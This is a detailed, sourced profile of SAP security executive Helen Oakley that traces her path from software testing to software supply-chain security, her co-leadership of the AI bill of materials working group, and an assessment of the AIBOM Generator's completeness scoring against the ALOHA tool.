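# Helen Oakley: a career from software testing to AI bills of materials

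## From software testing to supply-chain security at SAP, 2008 to early 2024

Helen Oakley is vice president of software and AI security at SAP, the German business software company. Outside SAP, she is known mostly for her volunteer work on AI bills of materials (AIBOMs), which are inventories of the models, datasets and other parts of an AI system. Her current title appears in *Helen Oakley*, a profile from the OWASP GenAI Security Project, a volunteer group that writes security guidance for AI. CyberRisk Alliance's *Helen Oakley*, a 2026 conference biography, has the same text word for word, so the two count as one source. Much of the published material about her career is duplicated in this way.

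Before working on AI, Oakley spent years on testing and releases for conventional software. She then moved into security and eventually specialized in the software supply chain.

### Software supply chains and SBOMs

A software supply chain is the code, tools, services and suppliers that go into building and delivering software. Much of it comes from outside the company that sells the product. Dmitry Raidman, whose company Cybeats sells a platform for managing component lists, said that 70 to 90% of the code in software products is open source in On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli's *Building Trust Through AI and Software Transparency* (2025), a podcast episode he recorded with Oakley. An attacker who gets malicious code into one popular component can therefore reach many products at once. On April 29, 2026, for example, four malicious packages appeared on npm, the main public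 registry of JavaScript code. According to the alert in SAP's *Security issue management*, they seemed to steal credentials and try to spread into other packages and code repositories.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a software product. Raidman compares it to the ingredients list on a packet of food. Khan and Goodwin's *What is a software bill of materials (SBOM)?* describes the baseline fields, which include each component's supplier, name, version, license and cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The SBOM also records which components depend on which others, including indirect dependencies, where a library the developer picks brings in other libraries.

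A buyer's tools must be able to read what a seller's tools wrote, so the industry needs common formats. The two main ones are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project. Both can hold the basic list, but Khan and Goodwin describe SPDX as strongest on open-source licensing and CycloneDX as built for security work such as tracking vulnerabilities.

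Developers had used SBOMs for years to keep track of open-source code before the SolarWinds breach of 2020 made them a matter of government policy. The attackers put malicious code into the company's trusted software updates, affecting about 18,000 organizations, including several US government agencies. In May 2021 a US executive order brought SBOMs into federal software purchasing. A list of components would probably not have revealed the SolarWinds attack, since the malicious code was inside the vendor's own product, but the breach did expose how little buyers knew about the software they were running.

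The vulnerability in Log4j, which became public in December 2021, is a better example. Log4j is a small Java library that programs use to write log files, and it was part of software on hundreds of millions of devices. Suppose an insurer has bought a claims system from a vendor. The system's SBOM lists log4j-core 2.14.1, a vulnerable version, and the dependency record shows that a report-writing module brought it in. The insurer can search its SBOMs for that name and version, find the claims system in seconds, and know which vendor to call. Without SBOMs, the insurer would have to write to every vendor to ask whether its software was affected, then wait for replies, and some vendors wouldn't know either.

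### Testing and release work at Camilion

The only detailed account of Oakley's career before December 2021 is Stackforce's *Helen Oakley*, a talent-search site's copy of her professional profile. The dates and duties that follow are therefore the profile's unconfirmed claims. The site has also added some machine-generated inferences, and the descriptions of her later posts read like promotional copy.

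Oakley started as a quality assurance engineer at Camilion Solutions in May 2008. She wrote and ran black-box tests, in which the tester sees only the program's inputs and outputs, and white-box tests, in which the tester also works from the code. She also automated tests with scripts and deployed the company's web application. In September 2010 she became quality assurance lead and DevOps engineer. She planned test projects, trained other testers, and installed and migrated the application on different technology stacks. From September 2012 she was project and release manager, and checked that each release had gone through every required step before it went out.

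Camilion was a Toronto company (Canadian Underwriter, 2013) that made software insurers used to design their products and decide which risks to take on. It had worked with SAP since 2008. On March 7, 2013, SAP (2013) announced that it planned to buy the company. Later that year, InsuranceTech's *SAP's Camilion Buy Fuels New Compliance-Focused Launch* (2013) treated the purchase as complete and reported that a Camilion product now had SAP in its name.

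Oakley's profile changes her employer from Camilion to SAP only in January 2014, but other Camilion staff also kept their old titles for a while after the acquisition. In November 2013 Kukreja and Krishnaswami (2013), a product manager and a vice president, still signed a guest post on SAP's insurance blog with their Camilion titles. Oakley's duties hardly changed. Her SAP entry repeats most of the Camilion one almost word for word and adds SAP's own technologies and product standards. No source states outright that she joined SAP through the acquisition, but it is very likely.

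Oakley has repeatedly been described as a former software developer, and one interview from the 2024 RSA Conference, a large annual security event, describes her journey from software development. None of the eleven posts that Stackforce lists up to April 2024 has "developer" in its title or writing product code among its main duties. The closest is the DevOps post, which involved scripting and deployment. She may have had an earlier job that the profile leaves out, but this is unlikely because the 18 years of experience it lists in 2026 go back exactly to 2008. The phrase "software development" is fair if it means the industry or the whole process of making and shipping a program, but the job history doesn't support the claim that she programmed for a living.

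When the hosts of On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli asked Oakley to introduce herself in 2025, she spoke about her product security team, which she said establishes security across SAP's software, and then about her volunteer projects. She did not mention a past as a developer.

### Security for banking and insurance products

Oakley moved into security in July 2015, when she became security test lead while still managing releases. Part of the job was penetration testing, in which a tester attacks a program, with permission, to find its weak points before someone else does. She used Burp Suite and OWASP ZAP, which let a tester read and alter the traffic between a browser and a server. At Camilion she had used a similar tool, Fiddler, to intercept web traffic and check that the application behaved as the test plan said it should. The technique is almost the same in penetration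 testing, but the aim is to find out whether someone can make the program do what it shouldn't. This is a fairly natural way into security for a tester, and it makes the missing developer years less puzzling.

She moved from release management to security in December 2016, becoming a security expert for SAP's banking and insurance applications. In January 2018 she became security product owner for the same portfolio, in charge of security assessments, penetration tests, data protection and compliance procedures for software used by heavily regulated customers.

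In November 2020 she became a product security architect, which meant telling teams what a design had to include before they built it, rather than testing the finished product. In July 2021 she became a senior product security architect and the owner of SAP's product security standard, the internal rulebook for development teams. She turned laws and industry standards into technical requirements. For example, a privacy law that entitles people to have their data deleted might become a requirement that every product be able to find and erase one person's records. Her job also included training and consulting, because teams had to learn how to meet these requirements.

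From this point on, the profile can be checked against other sources. Plurilock's *12 Days of Cyber Christmas*, a video interview from December 2021, introduces her as senior product security architect at SAP, and a 2022 speaker list from the event organizer siberX gives the same title.

### Leading Cyber Ladies, HackStudent and the 2022 award

By then Oakley had spent three years on community work alongside her job. According to her profile, she became involved in Leading Cyber Ladies, a volunteer network for women in cybersecurity, in November 2018, and co-founded and led its Toronto chapter. She later helped to run the whole network, whose website lists her as one of six members of the global committee. Biographies usually call her a co-founder of the network, but she did not start it. According to the website, it began nearly four years before she became involved, with a meetup in Israel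 in January 2015. Hila Meller, then an executive at CA Europe, had the idea and organized the meetup with the security researcher Keren Elazari. A speaker page, the PCI Security Standards Council's *Keren Elazari*, names Elazari as the founder.

The Toronto chapter meets roughly once a month for talks, panels and networking. On its Meetup page, also under the name Leading Cyber Ladies, the chapter encourages women to try out talks in front of a friendly audience and welcomes men as allies.

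At HackStudent, a group for children, Oakley taught cybersecurity sessions, mentored, and sat on the management team from October 2018 to December 2021, according to Stackforce. WiCyS Ontario, the provincial affiliate of another women's network, held its first meetup jointly with both groups on July 31, 2019, at an event of the Toronto security conference SecTor. The meetup announcement does not name Oakley, but it is some outside evidence that both groups were active in this period.

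Her biographies also describe her as one of the "Top 20 Canadian Women in Cybersecurity", generally without a year. The news outlet IT World Canada gave the award together with the Women in Security and Resilience Alliance and the Canadian Women in Security Forum. The award began in 2020, according to Defence Stories' *Celebrating Canadian Excellence* (2020), but Oakley received it in 2022. IT World Canada's list naming her is undated, but the first name on it is Enza Alexander, whose award is dated to 2022 in ISA Cybersecurity's *Enza Alexander honoured as one of Canada’s 2022 Top Women in Cybersecurity* (2022). The ceremony was on July 28, according to CIPS's notice, *Canada’s Top Women in Cybersecurity* (2022).

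According to ISA Cybersecurity, which was celebrating its own executive's inclusion, peers made the nominations and an independent panel of judges chose the 20 from more than 170 candidates. Oakley is number eight, but the list does not appear to be ranked, because the names run alphabetically by first name in three batches. The citation mentions her work on security controls and standards at SAP, and gives about as much space to Leading Cyber Ladies, HackStudent and her podcasts. It also confirms her HackStudent teaching, for which the only other source is the profile.

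### Supply-chain architect, 2022 to 2024

In February 2022, two months after the Log4j disclosure, Oakley became lead security architect for software supply-chain security, though nothing on record connects the two events. The profile lists this post alongside the senior architect post until April 2024, which would explain why the July 2022 award citation still used the older title. The earliest outside source for the new title dates from July 2023.

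Her main task was to automate SBOMs across all of SAP's build pipelines, the automated steps that compile, test and release software. An SBOM describes one version of a product, so a team needs a new one whenever it adds or updates a component. A company of SAP's size needs too many to produce by hand. SAP's products also use many technologies, each with its own way of pulling in outside code. She led the team of architects, senior developers and DevOps specialists who built the system, and set rules for using open-source and third-party components. According to the profile, her remit at this point included machine-learning software, but no second source from 2022 confirms that.

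The best outside evidence of her thinking in these years is *SAP's Helen Oakley on Protecting Human Well-Being by Securing Software Supply Chains*, an episode of the Future of Application Security podcast from July 26, 2023. She argued that as more devices that affect people's health and safety connect to networks, a compromised component can injure someone, so supply-chain security has to protect human life as well as infrastructure. The conversation also contrasted industries that were ahead in adoption with others that lagged.

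The misconceptions she discussed were about what an SBOM offers, and she then covered what organizations must do besides producing one. In the Log4j example, the insurer can learn from the list that the library is present, but not whether an attacker can reach the flaw in that particular product. The list also doesn't fix the flaw. For the first gap, Khan and Goodwin describe a companion document called the Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX), in which a vendor states whether a known vulnerability affects its product.

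She advised organizations to improve the quality of their SBOMs and to automate them. Quality matters because a search that finds no Log4j is reassuring only if the SBOM is complete. Viktor Peterson, co-founder of the SBOM company sbomify, has since argued to InfoQ that generic scanners do a poorer job than tools made for a particular programming ecosystem. Oakley also said a company that demands SBOMs from its vendors needs a way to take them in and analyze them.

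These were mainstream positions among people working on SBOMs. An RSA Conference podcast on Log4j had already presented transparency as a foundation that would not solve every problem, and had also called for automation. Oakley could add the experience of trying to do this inside a very large software company. The 2023 episode also covered the benefits and risks that AI would bring to supply chains, especially for transparency, a subject that would soon take up much of her volunteer time.

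In April 2024 SAP promoted her to director of secure software supply chains and secure development. She now led a team of senior security experts, developers and architects, and her responsibilities widened from SBOMs to the security of build pipelines, the automation of security checks for thousands of engineering teams, and AI transparency. A siberX biography and the episode notes of an interview with Resilient Cyber, a security podcast, describe the directorship in nearly the same words. She may well have written the biography herself, because she had sat on siberX's advisory board since 2019, according to her profile. The episode notes also list her as co-leader of the AIBOM Tiger Team, a volunteer group in the SBOM community that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) hosted. Her profile dates the start of that role to May 2024.

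## Leading the working group on AI bills of materials, 2024 to 2025

In May 2024 Oakley became one of the three leaders of the AIBOM Tiger Team. Its members met by video call to work out what AIBOMs are for and what they should contain. They finished one substantial document, a set of use cases, and released it as a final draft in June 2025.

### What an AIBOM records

Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on a language model from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. An ordinary SBOM for the chatbot lists the libraries that load and run the model, and perhaps the model file. It doesn't normally include what data the developers trained the model on, or whether they started from someone else's model. A model's behavior depends heavily on its training, so a problem in the training could affect the bank even if every library is sound.

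For each model, an AIBOM can list the publisher, version, license, size, architecture (the general design of the network), and configuration details such as training settings. It can also identify the base model, an existing model that the developers adapted with further training. For each dataset, it can list the source, how the creators collected and cleaned the data, and whether it includes personal information. Oakley said on On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli that an AIBOM can even cover energy consumption, though that has more to do with environmental reporting than with security.

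The base model is one of the more useful entries, because an adapted model can inherit flaws from the original, but it is often hard to fill in. Friedman and Leiserson (2026) point out in *Driving AI Transparency* that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, so these fields will often be empty for the most widely used models. They recommend recording each gap as a "known unknown". Allan Friedman led CISA's work on SBOMs until July 2025 and took part in many of the Tiger Team's meetings.

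### Earlier efforts

The idea of an AIBOM predates Oakley's group. In August 2023, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA wrote that SBOMs should cover AI models and the data they depend on. The US Army then asked companies for information on AIBOM tools. The security firm Trail of Bits published its answer in February 2024, three months before the Tiger Team began. *Our response to the US Army's RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (2024) said practical tools for automatically tracing where a model's data came from were "still years away".

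The maintainers of the SPDX format were further along. According to the SPDX AI Working Group's *Publications*, members gave a talk in September 2023 on the AI and dataset fields planned for SPDX 3.0. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba, Rashno and colleagues, 2025) describes how more than 90 contributors developed the standard and compared it with major regulations and six industry use cases. The SPDX group published a full guide to writing AIBOMs in SPDX in October 2024, when the Tiger Team did not yet have a complete first draft. CycloneDX also had fields for machine-learning models.

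This left the Tiger Team with a narrower job. The formats already had places for the information, but there was much less agreement on who would use it and which fields they would need. At its first minuted meeting, the team decided to pass any missing fields on to SPDX and CycloneDX instead of writing its own format. Elyas Rashno, Karen Bennet and Arthit Suriyawongkul all worked on the SPDX publications and also took part in Tiger Team meetings.

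### Oakley's case for AIBOMs

Oakley argued for AI bills of materials (AIBOMs) in several talks and interviews in 2024. She discussed how people build AI models and what dangers can be hidden in the parts on SC Magazine's podcast *Building AI BOMs*. In *Securing AI Ecosystems* (2024), a presentation dated September 17 on the website of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, she described AIBOMs as a way to improve security and trust and make innovation easier.

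According to the notes to her Resilient Cyber interview, Oakley argued that a company should start by identifying which kinds of AI models it is adopting and what risks they carry. Models and datasets from public sites such as Hugging Face may have vulnerabilities or poisoned data, which someone has tampered with to make a model misbehave. The company has to deal with these problems before it adopts a model, so it needs to know what the model is made of. She also argued that new laws, including the EU AI Act, would require more accountability for AI supply chains, and that companies have to monitor AI models because, unlike traditional software, they keep changing while in use.

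The argument about knowing the parts is the strongest, but it has the same limit as the argument for SBOMs. An AIBOM won't reveal that a dataset is poisoned, but once someone discovers the poisoning, a company can use the AIBOM to look up which of its models depend on that dataset. The legal argument was weaker in 2024. When the Tiger Team discussed compliance that August, it wrote in its notes that AI regulations did not explicitly cover the supply chain. The EU AI Act does require technical documentation on training data and software components for some systems, but as Friedman and Leiserson note, it doesn't require an AIBOM.

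Her point about models that keep changing is an argument for monitoring. An AIBOM describes a system at one moment, and Friedman and Leiserson say it can't fully capture how a system behaves as it runs. When the Tiger Team ran into this problem, members suggested a field to show whether a model updates dynamically, then agreed to start with models that a supplier ships as a finished version.

By April 2025 Oakley was also saying that a model's developer should ideally produce the AIBOM along with the model. An outsider can only collect what the developer has chosen to publish.

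### Who ran the Tiger Team

Oakley co-led the group as a volunteer, though biographies often say she did so "under CISA", which can make her sound like an official. She told On Location's hosts that she did this kind of work "for fun" outside SAP. CISA staff attended the meetings, advised on procedure and were supposed to help with publication, but they did not run the group. According to the notice that the SBOM community (2024) attaches to its documents, CISA provides a venue and logistical help but does not write the documents or endorse the views in them.

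Her two co-leaders, Daniel Bardenstein and Dmitry Raidman, both had a commercial interest in AIBOMs. Techstrong TV's *Manifest CTO Daniel Bardenstein on Creating AIBOMs to Extend SBOMs* (2025) introduces Bardenstein as chief technology officer of Manifest, which sells software for managing SBOMs and AIBOMs. Manifest's chief executive promotes AIBOMs in Help Net Security's *AIBOMs are the new SBOMs*. Raidman's company, Cybeats, markets itself to the same readers with a guide, *AI Bill of Materials (AIBOM)*. Shared expectations about AIBOMs would help both companies find customers, though that doesn't make the use cases wrong.

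### From the first workshop to a list of use cases

The effort grew out of a workshop at the RSA Conference in May 2024. Oakley later said that she and her colleagues started the work on use cases there. Security Boulevard's *SBOMs Top of Mind at RSAC 2024* (2024) reports that she, Raidman and Friedman were at a standing-room-only SBOM meetup on the conference's opening night.

The group's minutes, AIBOM Tiger Team's *SBOM for AI (AIBOM) Tiger Team working group*, record most of what happened next and begin with a meeting on June 24, 2024. The members agreed there, without objection, to cover only SBOMs for AI software, models and datasets, and to leave the rest of AI security and governance to others. They also agreed to put off arguing about names so that they could get something done, and to run no more than two projects at a time. Oakley's first task was to set up a public page for the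 group on GitHub, a site for sharing code and documents.

By mid-July members had listed at least 11 proposed use cases in a spreadsheet, many of which overlapped. On July 22 they set out to reduce these to between five and eight, each distinct and with a clear business outcome. They combined three proposals about keeping an inventory of models, and another three about the risks of products with AI from outside suppliers. They also broadened a proposal on intellectual property to include fair use.

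On August 5, the group divided over a proposal on tracing bugs. Some members thought an AIBOM should record defects in a model as it would vulnerabilities, while others wanted to track them elsewhere. It was also hard to say what counts as a defect. One example was a model that tends to classify colors differently, which a user might need to know about even though nobody would call it a security hole. At the same meeting the members chose compliance as their first priority, followed by vulnerabilities and then risk assessment.

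Compliance was an odd place to start, since there was little law on AIBOMs. In November the group noted that only seven policies worldwide explicitly mentioned bills of materials. Cassie Crossley of Schneider Electric suggested assuming that laws calling for "AI transparency" implicitly called for AIBOMs. This was a generous reading, since a company can meet a transparency rule with ordinary documents.

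The team held a second workshop on September 12, 2024, in Denver during SBOM-a-Rama, a CISA event for the SBOM community. The event page, AIBOM Tiger Team's *AIBOM Workshop at SBOM-a-Rama* (2024), names Oakley, Raidman and Amy Villaseñor as hosts. About 30 people attended in person and about 40 online, but these counts overlap because some people in the room also connected online.

### The final draft and its use cases

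In November 2024 the leaders were considering a release on February 3, 2025, but on that date several use cases still needed work. The team collected public comments between May 21 and June 4 and announced the final draft, version 0.3, on June 23.

AppSec Adventures' *SBOM for AI Tiger Team Advances AI Transparency* lists the draft's six use cases as compliance, vulnerability management, tracking open-source models, third-party risk, intellectual property, and reproducibility. The list does not include another proposal, on designing AI products securely from the start, which members had suggested dropping in February.

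An example from the July 2024 meeting shows what the inventory is for. A member wanted to be able to ask which models in a company had been trained on LAION-5B, a public dataset of several billion image links with captions. Suppose researchers discover that some of those images are illegal to possess or use, and a retailer wants to know whether it has a problem. It uses three image models:

- The AIBOM for the first model lists LAION-5B as training data, so a simple search finds it.
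- The retailer made the second model by training the first one further on its own product photos. The new model's AIBOM lists only those photos under training data, but it names the first model as its base. A search that follows this link finds the second model too.
- The third model comes from a supplier that does not disclose its training data. The AIBOM can only say "unknown", so the retailer has to ask the supplier.

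A search for the dataset's name would therefore find only one of the two models that the retailer can trace to LAION-5B. It could also miss a model trained on a filtered copy of the dataset that has another name. Friedman and Leiserson make a similar point about datasets with several names, and recommend an integrity reference, such as a cryptographic hash, to identify the exact version. A filtered copy would have a different hash, so the retailer would also need a record of which dataset it came from.

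### What Oakley did, and what others did

According to the AIBOM Tiger Team's minutes, Oakley did much of the organizing and editing. She split the first long document into separate files so that several people could write at once, then merged the finished parts into one draft. She worked on the descriptions of the roles that would use an AIBOM, led the cleanup before public review, and took on the feedback form. She also started matching the use cases to data fields, with a spreadsheet she offered as a starting point.

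The minutes record tasks and don't show who wrote each sentence, but other people clearly supplied much of the content. Ameya Naik led the first discussion of compliance, and Suriyawongkul worked on that use case later. Victor Lu presented two proposals, Shafia Zubair worked on secure design, and Raymond Sheh contributed a further use case. Emily Fox of Red Hat, who had experience with such reviews, explained how to sort and settle comments. Bardenstein handled much of the schedule and took on intellectual property after a call for volunteers, while Raidman organized the writers' weekly calls. Oakley is accurately described as a co-leader, but saying she wrote the use cases would give her too much credit.

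### "AI SBOM" or "SBOM for AI"

In January 2025 the group returned to the argument about names, which it had put off in June 2024. Oakley had drafted a one-page introduction called "SBOM for AI", which was perhaps not the best term, according to the notes from the discussion. On February 3 the members on the call voted 13 to 4 for "AI SBOM" over "SBOM for AI". In May the question was still on the agenda, and Friedman was due to send an email about the decision. The June draft used the losing name in its title, *SBOM for AI Use Cases*. The reason for the change isn't in the minutes.

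Oakley told On Location's hosts that the older name, AIBOM, made people think "this is a different thing from the SBOM, but it's not". In her view, AI is software, so an AIBOM is an SBOM with extra information about models and data. Either name in the vote would have made this clear. A company that treats the two as separate might produce an AIBOM and forget the ordinary libraries, where an attacker could still find a flaw like the one in Log4j.

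Sajeeb Lohani of the security company Bugcrowd similarly wanted AI dependencies to go into SBOMs rather than separate AIBOMs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Greater AI Supply Chain Transparency as GenAI Adoption Surges* (2025). But the rebranding didn't catch on. Friedman and Leiserson still wrote "AIBOM" in 2026, though they insisted that every AIBOM must include or accompany a full SBOM.

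### The stall at CISA

The plan was to post the use cases on GitHub and then have CISA publish them. On June 9, 2025, Bardenstein said the report was "weeks away from completion" (Livesay, 2025, *Community-led SBOM project identifying AI use cases enters final stages at CISA*). The GitHub version came out two weeks later. Friedman left CISA in July, and the AIBOM Tiger Team's August 18 minutes listed the timeline for CISA's version as undefined, "awaiting for new leadership".

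By then the team had started its next task, a short list of the most important AIBOM fields. In July the target was ten fields. At the August meeting the members discussed moving this work to the OWASP GenAI Security Project. Most accepted the idea, and Oakley agreed to talk to the project's leaders.

CISA had almost certainly not published the use cases by June 2026. The SPDX AI Working Group's page includes events as late as November 2025 but still lists the June 2025 draft as the latest version. In June 2026, Friedman and Leiserson cited the document as a community report on GitHub, and Friedman would very likely have known if CISA had published it. The draft has still found some readers. Red Hat Research's *AI BOM for Compliance and Security* links to it, although one of that project's members, Marek Grac, also belonged to the Tiger Team.

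The end of Oakley's role is harder to date. She was active until at least September 29, 2025, when she attended the last meeting recorded in the minutes, which still list her as a lead. At that meeting, SPDX contributors showed how their fields matched the use cases. Biographies are less reliable evidence, because hosts reuse old ones and profiles may give only rough dates. There is no record that her role or the group formally ended.

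### The CISA and G7 minimum elements

CISA did later issue joint guidance on AIBOMs with its G7 partners, announced on May 12, 2026 (CISA, 2026). The text, by the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), lists about 50 pieces of information in seven groups: the AIBOM document itself, the whole AI system, its models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. It does not cover energy use. The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Morgan Lewis says in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026) that it could help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act.

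Friedman and Leiserson doubt that a list described in its own text as "not mandatory" can serve as a minimum. They also find some entries, such as "security controls", too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently, and they object that the G7 did not build the list on community input. Friedman has a stake in this argument because he spent years running processes based on such input, but the document supports his claim. It describes a consensus among G7 government experts, who worked between August 2025 and February 2026 in a project led by the Italian and German cybersecurity agencies.

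The guidance doesn't name individual contributors or cite the Tiger Team's use cases. The team may have had some influence, because CISA employees attended its meetings and one of them, Divjot Bawa, prepared a comparison of possible minimum elements for it in July 2025. But no source traces any part of the G7 list to the team or to Oakley, so she should not get credit for it.

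## The AIBOM Generator and its transfer to OWASP, 2025 to 2026

While the Tiger Team was finishing its use cases, Oakley and Raidman built a tool that generates AIBOMs for models on Hugging Face. They presented it in April 2025 at the group's third workshop, during the RSA Conference. The next day Oakley told On Location With Sean Martin And Marco Ciappelli that the tool was "first on the market", meaning the first open-source tool to generate an AIBOM in CycloneDX format for a Hugging Face model.

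Oakley said making an AIBOM was complicated and took several tools. Raidman said people kept asking him, on LinkedIn and in person, how to make one. They could already produce SBOMs for ordinary software, but he knew of no tool that filled in the AI fields in CycloneDX and SPDX. He and Oakley started with Hugging Face because so many organizations get their models there.

Since Oakley still wanted developers to supply AIBOMs themselves, the tool was a stopgap for models that came without one.

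### How the tool works

The tool first appeared under the name Aetheris AI. Its *AI SBOM Generator API Documentation* uses DeepSeek-R1, a language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as an example. The values below come from the sample output in that documentation, dated July 2025, not from a live run.

1. The user enters the model's Hugging Face name, deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-R1, or its web address.
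2. The tool collects the structured data that Hugging Face holds on the model, such as its publisher. It then reads the model card and the configuration files, which hold technical details.
3. For anything still missing, it searches the free text of the model card for set patterns of words. If that fails, it infers a value from the context or, as a last resort, inserts a placeholder. Each value gets a confidence level, and low-confidence values are not supposed to count toward the score.
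4. It puts each value into a CycloneDX field. The publisher, deepseek-ai, goes into a field for the supplier, and "text-generation" goes into one for the model's main purpose. The model itself becomes a component of the type "machine-learning-model".
5. It returns the AIBOM as a JSON file, a text format that other software can process, along with a readable view, a checklist of fields and a completeness score out of 100.

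The tool takes 5 to 15 seconds to process a simple model and up to two minutes for a large one. Users can also run it from the command line and get tips on improving a model's documentation, according to the current version's GitHub page, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *AIBOM Generator*.

The score in the 2025 documentation covers 29 fields in five categories. In each category, the tool multiplies the share of fields it filled by the category's maximum points. For example, DeepSeek-R1 has 2 of the 14 model-card fields, so it gets 2/14 × 30 = 4.3 points in that category.

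| Category | Fields filled | Maximum points | Points for DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required CycloneDX fields | 4 of 4 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Metadata, such as purpose and supplier | 2 of 5 | 20 | 8.0 |
| Basic facts about the model | 5 of 5 | 20 | 20.0 |
| Model-card information | 2 of 14 | 30 | 4.3 |
| External references | 1 of 1 | 10 | 10.0 |
| **Total** | **14 of 29** | **100** | **62.3** |

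The documentation also describes extra weight for more important fields, but the sample counts every field within a category equally.

On Aetheris AI's scale, 62.3 means "adequate documentation with some missing elements". This is generous for a record with fewer than half its fields filled and nothing on how DeepSeek trained or evaluated the model. The four required fields hold details such as the file's format and serial number, which the tool fills in automatically, so every model starts with 20 points. One of the two model-card fields counted as filled is for limitations, and its sample text, "Model may have limitations in certain domains", is true of any model. None of the 29 fields is specifically for training datasets or the base model, the two entries the retailer's search for LAION-5B relied on.

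### ALOHA and the claim to be first

Researchers at the Italian universities of Salerno and Sannio had built a tool for the same job. *ALOHA* (D'Avino, Nocera and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that takes the name of a Hugging Face model, collects its documentation and writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format. The researchers had searched GitHub and Google without finding another such tool, so they also thought theirs was the first available to the public.

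ALOHA was working before Oakley and Raidman's tool. The sample AIBOM in the paper is dated February 28, 2025, and the researchers evaluated ALOHA that month. In an early May copy of *aibom-generator*, Aetheris AI's public code folder for Oakley and Raidman's tool, the oldest files were about a month old. Oakley and Raidman may have written some of the code earlier, but they didn't launch the tool until the end of April.

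The date when outsiders could first download ALOHA is less clear. The paper links to a copy in a public archive, and some of the paper's web references were last checked on March 21, but the conference where it appeared was in June. ALOHA probably came out first, which would make Oakley's claim wrong. The claim would still be wrong if narrowed to open-source tools, CycloneDX or Hugging Face, because ALOHA fits all three. Oakley may not have known about it.

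Sources close to the project have since repeated the claim. One is *AIBOM generator finds new home at OWASP to boost AI transparency*, an article SC Media produced in partnership with the OWASP GenAI Security Project. A 2026 biography from CyberRisk Alliance goes further, calling Oakley the "original creator" of the first open-source generator without mentioning Raidman. SC Media credits both, which fits how they presented the tool in 2025.

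D'Avino and colleagues also measured how much information this method can recover. They randomly sampled 312 of the 1,643 Hugging Face models with at least 100 downloads and 100 likes, then checked 12 fields in each AIBOM. ALOHA filled 61% of the entries. It found a license for 91% of the models, but datasets for only 28% and performance metrics for 13%. Just two models had any environmental information.

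The researchers then read the model cards to find out why the other 1,470 entries were empty. In 78% of cases the card didn't contain the information. In almost all the rest, the information was in a section that ALOHA didn't connect to the right field. Hugging Face offers publishers a template, but many use their own headings. Among the 10,000 most downloaded models, 1,189 had a section headed "Usage" where the template has "Uses". The researchers matched the common variants by hand and still missed some. Better software could recover roughly a fifth of the missing entries, but only the publishers can supply most of the others.

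Some of the same researchers (D'Avino, Ahmed and colleagues) sent AIBOMs made with ALOHA to the owners of popular models and asked whether they found them useful. The owners could add these files to their own pages. This is closer to what Oakley originally wanted, because an owner can correct the file before publishing it.

### What the completeness score measures

University of Alabama researchers Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran the largest test of Oakley and Raidman's tool. For *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, they used the OWASP version on 97,940 models, each with more than 100 downloads. The average score was 54.3, and all scores fell between 46.6 and 68.7.

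Even the worst score is high because of the scoring method. The lowest results in the five categories were 20, 8, 14.3, 1.8 and 5 points, which add up to 49.1. The version in the study also takes off 5% when a model lacks five or more "important" fields, and 10% or 20% when it lacks several "critical" ones. Taking 5% off 49.1 gives 46.6, the lowest score in the study. A model with almost no documentation therefore still gets nearly 47 out of 100. The same 5% penalty would lower DeepSeek-R1's sample score from 62.3 to 59.2, which Aetheris AI's scale would rate as having "significant gaps".

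A filled field may also contain nothing useful. Erfan and colleagues found a description in 99.99% of the AIBOMs, but only 211 of them, or 0.22%, had more than placeholder text.

The generator also almost certainly misses information that publishers have provided. It left the fields for intended use and performance metrics empty for all 97,940 models, whereas ALOHA had found information on use for 25% of its sample and performance metrics for 13%. ALOHA's sample consisted of more popular models, but many of those should also have been among the Alabama group's 97,940. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the way the generator extracts data may affect which fields appear, so a low score can result from the extraction as well as from gaps in the publisher's documentation.

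The individual fields are more informative than the total. Of the models that both linked to a research paper and named a dataset, 49% had an entry for technical limitations, compared with 7% of those that did neither. This suggests the tool picks up some real differences in how carefully publishers document their models. Erfan and colleagues advise users to check the separate categories and fields before relying on an AIBOM, which is good advice because the total varies little.

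### Disclosure is not assurance

Even if the tool extracted everything, the AIBOM would still only record what the supplier declares. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, made this objection to the CISA and G7 minimum elements in CSO Online's *CISA’s AI SBOM guidance pushes software supply-chain oversight into new territory* (2026). He said they create visibility but "do not create assurance", and that they can't prove that a vendor has disclosed every dependency, that its datasets are lawful or that its security controls work. For higher-risk systems, he wanted buyers to ask for other evidence too, including the results of simulated attacks.

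Gogia was talking about documents that vendors supply, but his objection applies even more strongly to the AIBOM Generator, because a model's publisher may never have seen the AIBOM that the tool produces. A publisher might name a well-known, clean dataset in its model card but train the model on a poisoned copy. The tool would still put the clean dataset's name in the AIBOM and count the field as filled, because it never compares the claim with the model itself.

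Oakley made a fairly modest claim for AIBOMs in 2025. She told On Location that they would give "visibility into those risks" that come from a system's dependencies, and complained that people were forgetting basic controls such as authorization, which limits what a user or program may do. The project's later announcement, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Evolving AI Transparency* (2025), makes a stronger claim, presenting the generator as a way to learn how "complete and trustworthy" a model's documentation is, but nothing in the scoring tests trustworthiness. The tool's web page, OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP AIBOM Generator*, more accurately says the score helps users find gaps in documentation.

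The best case for AIBOMs is that buyers can check a supplier's written claims, hold the supplier to them, and see from any empty fields what to ask. Sakshi Grover, a research manager at the market research firm IDC, told CSO Online that buyers should ask vendors where their models and training data came from. An AIBOM gives them a place to start. None of this refutes Gogia's point about assurance, since he doesn't claim that AIBOMs are useless.

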